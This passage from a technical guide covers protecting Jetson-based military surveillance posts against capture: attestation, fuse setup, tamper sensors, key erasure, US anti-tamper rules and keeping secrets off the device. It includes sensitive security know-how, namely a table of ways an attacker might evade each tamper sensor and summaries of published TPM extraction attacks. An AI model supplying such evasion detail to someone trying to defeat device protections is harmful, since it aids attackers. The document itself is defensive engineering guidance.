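4. It compares the registers with values calculated from its own copy of the release.

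The random number stops an adversary from replaying an old answer.

#### What the registers cover

According to a reply, apparently from NVIDIA's staff, in the 2026 forum thread *fTPM still failing with 0xffff0008 after EKS/EKB regeneration*, the measurements of MB2, the TEE's software and UEFI all go into register 0. NVIDIA's guide also mentions the kernel, but not the inference program or the engine file. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can hash files before a program opens them, and the owner should use it or something similar to measure the model.

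The user who started the thread had a fused Orin Nano whose fTPM answered commands, but the boot registers stayed at zero after every start. An fTPM will sign zeros too, so a valid signature alone proves little. An assessor should install two different signed versions of UEFI and check that register 0 changes.

All these measurements date from when the software loaded. An intruder who takes over a running program an hour later does not change them.

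#### Fuses the fTPM needs

The fTPM's identity starts from KDK0, a 32-byte secret fuse that must differ on every device. The owner must burn it before the SecurityMode fuse, so a post already locked without it can never gain a hardware-backed fTPM. The fTPM also needs bits 11 and 13 of BootSecurityInfo set, which changes the earlier example value from 0x3E9 to 0x2BE9.

NVIDIA's key-generation tool can give every device the same KDK0, which is convenient for bench testing but would be disastrous in a fleet. NVIDIA advises discarding each KDK0 after producing the fuse package and certificates, because a stolen list of these keys would help a thief impersonate every post. SecEdge, NVIDIA's security partner, sells a version with an online activation service, but a government that uses it must also trust SecEdge.

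Moving to a newer branch of Jetson Linux can break attestation. A later edition of NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM* warns that RSA identity keys from Jetson Linux 36.4.4 are incompatible with the process in 38.4 and later. If the government moved all 200 posts without preparing for this, they could all fail attestation, and headquarters couldn't tell a tampered post from an intact one. NVIDIA's options are to keep the old fTPM software, switch to elliptic-curve keys or issue new RSA certificates. Issuing elliptic-curve certificates from the start would be easiest.

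#### What a disconnected post can prove

Headquarters can't check a device at a post with no communications link, but a technician on site can run the same check with a handheld computer. The handheld needs only public certificates and the expected register values, so losing it exposes no secrets.

When the post reconnects, its attestation covers only the latest start. Agents could have run altered software for a week, then restored the original and restarted the post. A TPM also signs a count of its restarts, so headquarters can at least investigate if the count shows four restarts but the post's log shows one power cut. A laboratory should check whether restoring an old copy of the disk also restores an old count.

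The example threat model requires headquarters to discover altered software or an altered model the next time the device connects. Attestation can meet this requirement if the alteration is still present and the measurements include the model.

#### What a compromised TEE could forge

The fTPM runs inside OP-TEE, so an attacker who controls OP-TEE can probably read its signing keys and sign any register values they choose. They could do this on another computer after the post is gone.

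Measuring OP-TEE doesn't solve the problem. Before OP-TEE starts, MB2 hashes it and stores the hash in a log because the fTPM isn't ready to process it yet. A malicious OP-TEE could then replace its own hash with the expected one.

A stolen key remains useful after a patch, because NVIDIA derives the fTPM's main secret from KDK0, the serial number, fixed text and a random seed in the EKB, none of which depends on the software version. The owner can change the fTPM's identity by putting a new seed in the EKB. But an attacker who took the secret derived from KDK0 and can read the new EKB can calculate the new identity too, in which case the module has to be replaced.

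#### A separate TPM chip

A separate TPM has its own processor and memory, and its manufacturer installs the identity certificate. An attacker who controls OP-TEE can make the chip sign data but can't easily copy its keys. Firmware TPMs are also vulnerable to attacks on the main processor. In *faulTPM* (2023), Jacob, Werling and colleagues used voltage faults to extract the secrets of AMD's firmware TPM with a few hours of physical access.

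The weak point of a separate chip is its wiring. Denis Andzakovic showed in *Extracting BitLocker Keys from a TPM* (2019) that someone with cheap equipment can read a laptop's disk key as it travels from the chip to the processor. On a Jetson, the chip would sit on the carrier board, so attackers could also connect the genuine chip to a different module.

For now the choice is mostly theoretical. In *Measured Boot Implementation with OP-TEE and TF-A on Jetson Orin Nano*, nik01flink got an Infineon TPM working under Linux, but its registers showed no start-up measurements. A 2025 reply, apparently from NVIDIA, said that Jetson did not yet support separate TPMs and that OP-TEE and UEFI would both need drivers. A buyer who wants a separate TPM should ask whether this has changed.

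### When a post is lost

With four expected captures a year, the government needs a written procedure that a duty officer can follow at three in the morning. For posts that normally report every hour, it might look like this:

| When | What headquarters does | If it was a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No report for six hours | Suspends the post's credentials, withholds its model key and sends a patrol | Staff restore access by radio |
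| The patrol finds it gone or opened, or 72 hours pass | Revokes its certificates and replaces every key it shared with other posts | A technician sets the post up again |
| The same day | Warns people and units that appear in its stored data | Some people receive a needless warning |
| The following weeks | Replaces the model and changes what the captor could study | The new model arrives early |

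The suspension has to be easy to reverse, or officers will hesitate to use it in bad weather. The post also has to keep working on its own while suspended, because otherwise an adversary could shut down 50 posts by jamming them for six hours.

Revocation takes effect immediately for anything that headquarters checks itself. It is slower between posts, because a post that is out of contact doesn't receive notice that its neighbour's certificate has been revoked. Certificates that last seven days limit the delay to a week, provided the post checking them has a reliable clock. A radio key shared by the whole fleet is the worst case, because the operator has to replace it on the other 199 posts.

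Once a device is lost, headquarters should assume that the adversary will eventually have the model. A model retrained on the same pictures will have different weights but probably many of the same blind spots, so the laboratory should make patterns that fool the old model, add pictures of them to the training data, and test the new model against patterns left out of that data. The adversary has also learned where the camera pointed and what triggered reports from the post, so moving the cameras at neighbouring posts may help as much as replacing the model.

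A post that reappears should go to the laboratory and never return to service. The operator can rehearse this by removing a post without telling the duty officer and timing how long its credentials keep working.

### Erasing keys when someone opens the case

Zeroisation means deliberately erasing keys or data before a captor can recover them. Overwriting the AGX Orin's 64 gigabytes of storage at 200 megabytes a second takes 320 seconds, and flash memory may still keep old copies in spare areas. Erasing a 32-byte key takes far less than a second and makes everything encrypted with it unreadable, as long as no other copy of the key exists.

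That condition is hard to meet on a Jetson. The owner can't erase OemK1, because SecurityMode blocks further changes to the fuse. A program can erase the EKB or the disk's LUKS header, but both are in ordinary storage, so agents who opened the post last month may have copied them. With those copies and the intact fuse, they could restore what the program erased.

The owner can avoid this by keeping part of the disk's passphrase outside the module. A small security chip on the carrier board holds a random 32-byte key in battery-powered memory, and the start-up script combines it with the passphrase from the TEE. If the chip erases its key, old copies of the storage are no longer enough to unlock the disk. The tamper sensors must also cover the wiring between the chip and the module, because the key crosses it at every start. The chip must also reset the module when it detects tampering, since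 a running post has the decrypted model and the disk's master key in memory.

#### Triggers and false alarms

| Trigger | What it detects | Common false alarm | How an attacker might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lid switch | Someone opening the case | A loose screw | Cutting through another side |
| Light sensor | An opened or drilled case | A cracked seal | Working in the dark |
| Wire mesh around the electronics | Drilling or cutting | Frost or vibration damage | Bridging the wires in a laboratory |
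| Motion sensor | Removal from the mast | Wind or animals | Opening the post where it stands |
| Too long without contact | A stolen post | Jamming or a broken radio | Finishing before the time runs out |

If each of 200 posts had one false alarm every ten years, there would be 20 false erasures a year. With four captures a year, five out of six erasures would be mistakes. An adversary could also disable posts by kicking them to trigger erasure.

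A graded response makes erasure less disruptive. If the motion sensor trips, the post deletes only the key to its good model, and headquarters can send that key again. If someone cuts the mesh, the chip erases its part of the disk passphrase. Headquarters can keep a backup of that part and restore it after a technician inspects the post.

#### When the attacker cuts the power first

An erasure program on the Jetson works only while the Jetson is running. A captor can stop it by disconnecting the battery before opening the case, and can then work on the storage without interruption. A bank of capacitors can supply the 120 joules needed to run the module at 60 watts for two more seconds. This gives the program time to erase a header, but a captor who has already damaged the software can still prevent the erasure.

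A separate chip is better suited to this because it needs so little power. If it draws 10 microamps, a 1,000 milliamp-hour battery could run it for 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, though cold and ageing would shorten this. Cutting the battery's wires destroys the key, as intended. A flat battery also destroys it, so technicians have to replace batteries on a schedule. Memory holds data for longer without power when it is cold, so the chip should actively overwrite the key and treat a sudden drop in temperature as an attack.

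#### What Jetson leaves to the enclosure

NVIDIA's index of Jetson security features lists secure boot, disk encryption and the fTPM, but not tamper sensors or emergency key erasure. A reply in *How to implement Secure ERASE on Jetson AGX Xavier Industrial* suggested putting that older module into recovery mode and reinstalling its software, which erases the internal storage. That may be enough for a unit going back to a warehouse, but it isn't practical during a raid.

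Other manufacturers build the missing functions into their chips. Microchip's *Tamper Control Registers and Detection Logic* describes a processor that can clear stored keys immediately when it receives a signal from a tamper switch, even without a running clock. A carrier-board maker could put a chip like this beside the Orin. The owner would also need to buy or design the sensors, the battery and the case.

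A rugged case is not necessarily tamper-resistant. Connect Tech's *Sentry-X2 MIL-Rugged System Powered by NVIDIA® Jetson AGX Orin™ Industrial* advertises testing to IP67 and MIL-STD-810H. These standards cover dust, water, shock and similar conditions, but do not test whether an adversary can open the case with hand tools.

### What US rules ask for

Only the outline of American anti-tamper policy is public. The US Department of Defense directive *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015, last amended in 2020) defines anti-tamper as engineering meant to "prevent or delay" the exploitation of critical program information. Protection should depend on how much harm a compromise would cause and how exposed the system will be. A programme that needs it must write an anti-tamper plan, and people outside the programme must evaluate the result. Before a system containing such information is exported, the directive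 also requires confirmation that these protections are in place.

The directive applies only to systems that contain critical program information, and it does not require any particular sensor or coating. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2004 that programme managers had trouble identifying which technologies were critical. For the 200 posts, a list of secret target types might count as critical program information, but the vehicle detector might not.

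The U.S. Army has moved towards accepting more risk with small drones. Its *Department of the Army Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Cybersecurity Interim Guidance* (2026) covers aircraft of up to 55 pounds, except those that collect intelligence. It exempts drones from the usual security authorisation if they and their controllers never connect to the department's network. Commanders, typically colonels, must still ensure that the data on the drones is protected, including on any that use Jetson hardware, but the memo does not explain how.

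FIPS 140-3, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), is more specific about hardware and sets four security levels. The table draws on summaries in AMD's *Physical Security* (2024) and by the security-testing company atsec (2019).

| Level | Main physical requirements | How an AGX Orin compares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | Probably meets this as sold |
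| 2 | Opaque cover that shows signs of tampering | Needs a suitable enclosure |
| 3 | Strong case or coating, tamper detection on covers and doors, immediate erasure of unprotected keys | Needs sensors, a battery and a security chip |
| 4 | Tamper detection around the whole device, protection against abnormal conditions and fault injection | Impractical for the whole computer |

FIPS 140-3 level 4 is impractical partly because a sealed mesh around a 60-watt computer makes it hard to cool. A better plan is to put a small chip validated at level 3 or 4 on the carrier board and keep the external key in that chip. The certificate then covers only the chip, not the weights in Orin's memory, so a supplier who advertises a "FIPS 140-3 Level 3" surveillance post may be describing only one small component. NIST also warns that conformance does not guarantee that a module is secure.

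### Carrying less

Keeping secrets off the device is often the cheapest protection, because a captor can't extract what was never there. For instance, the secret classifier that an earlier example put in the TEE could run at headquarters instead. The public detector on the post would crop each vehicle from the image and send the crop there for identification. A 20-kilobyte crop takes about 0.16 seconds to send at one megabit a second. The list of vehicle types that interest the government never leaves headquarters. The drawback is that if the link is jammed and the post doesn't store the crops, it can report only "vehicle" when the link returns.

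The post doesn't need to be able to read its stored pictures either. It can encrypt each one with a fresh key, encrypt that key with headquarters' public key, and delete the unencrypted copies of both. The matching private key stays at headquarters, so a captor who extracts every secret on the post still can't decrypt the pictures already stored. This gives strong protection for little effort, but it doesn't work for data that the device has to read, such as the terrain images on the Zaporizhzhia module.

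Trimming a drone's navigation map to a strip along its route exposes less terrain data if the drone is captured, but it also reveals where the drone was going. For a 50-kilometre flight, a strip two kilometres wide covers 100 square kilometres, while a square map 50 kilometres on each side covers 2,500. The larger map is safer if the route is more sensitive than the map data.

An expiry date on a key helps only if someone other than the key's holder enforces it. Headquarters can refuse a week-old radio credential no matter who presents it, but a key that decrypts a model file will always decrypt that file, and a captor can ignore its expiry date. The operator should therefore send the good model's key only for the weeks when a post needs it, use a new key for each release, and have the post delete both the key and the encrypted file afterwards.
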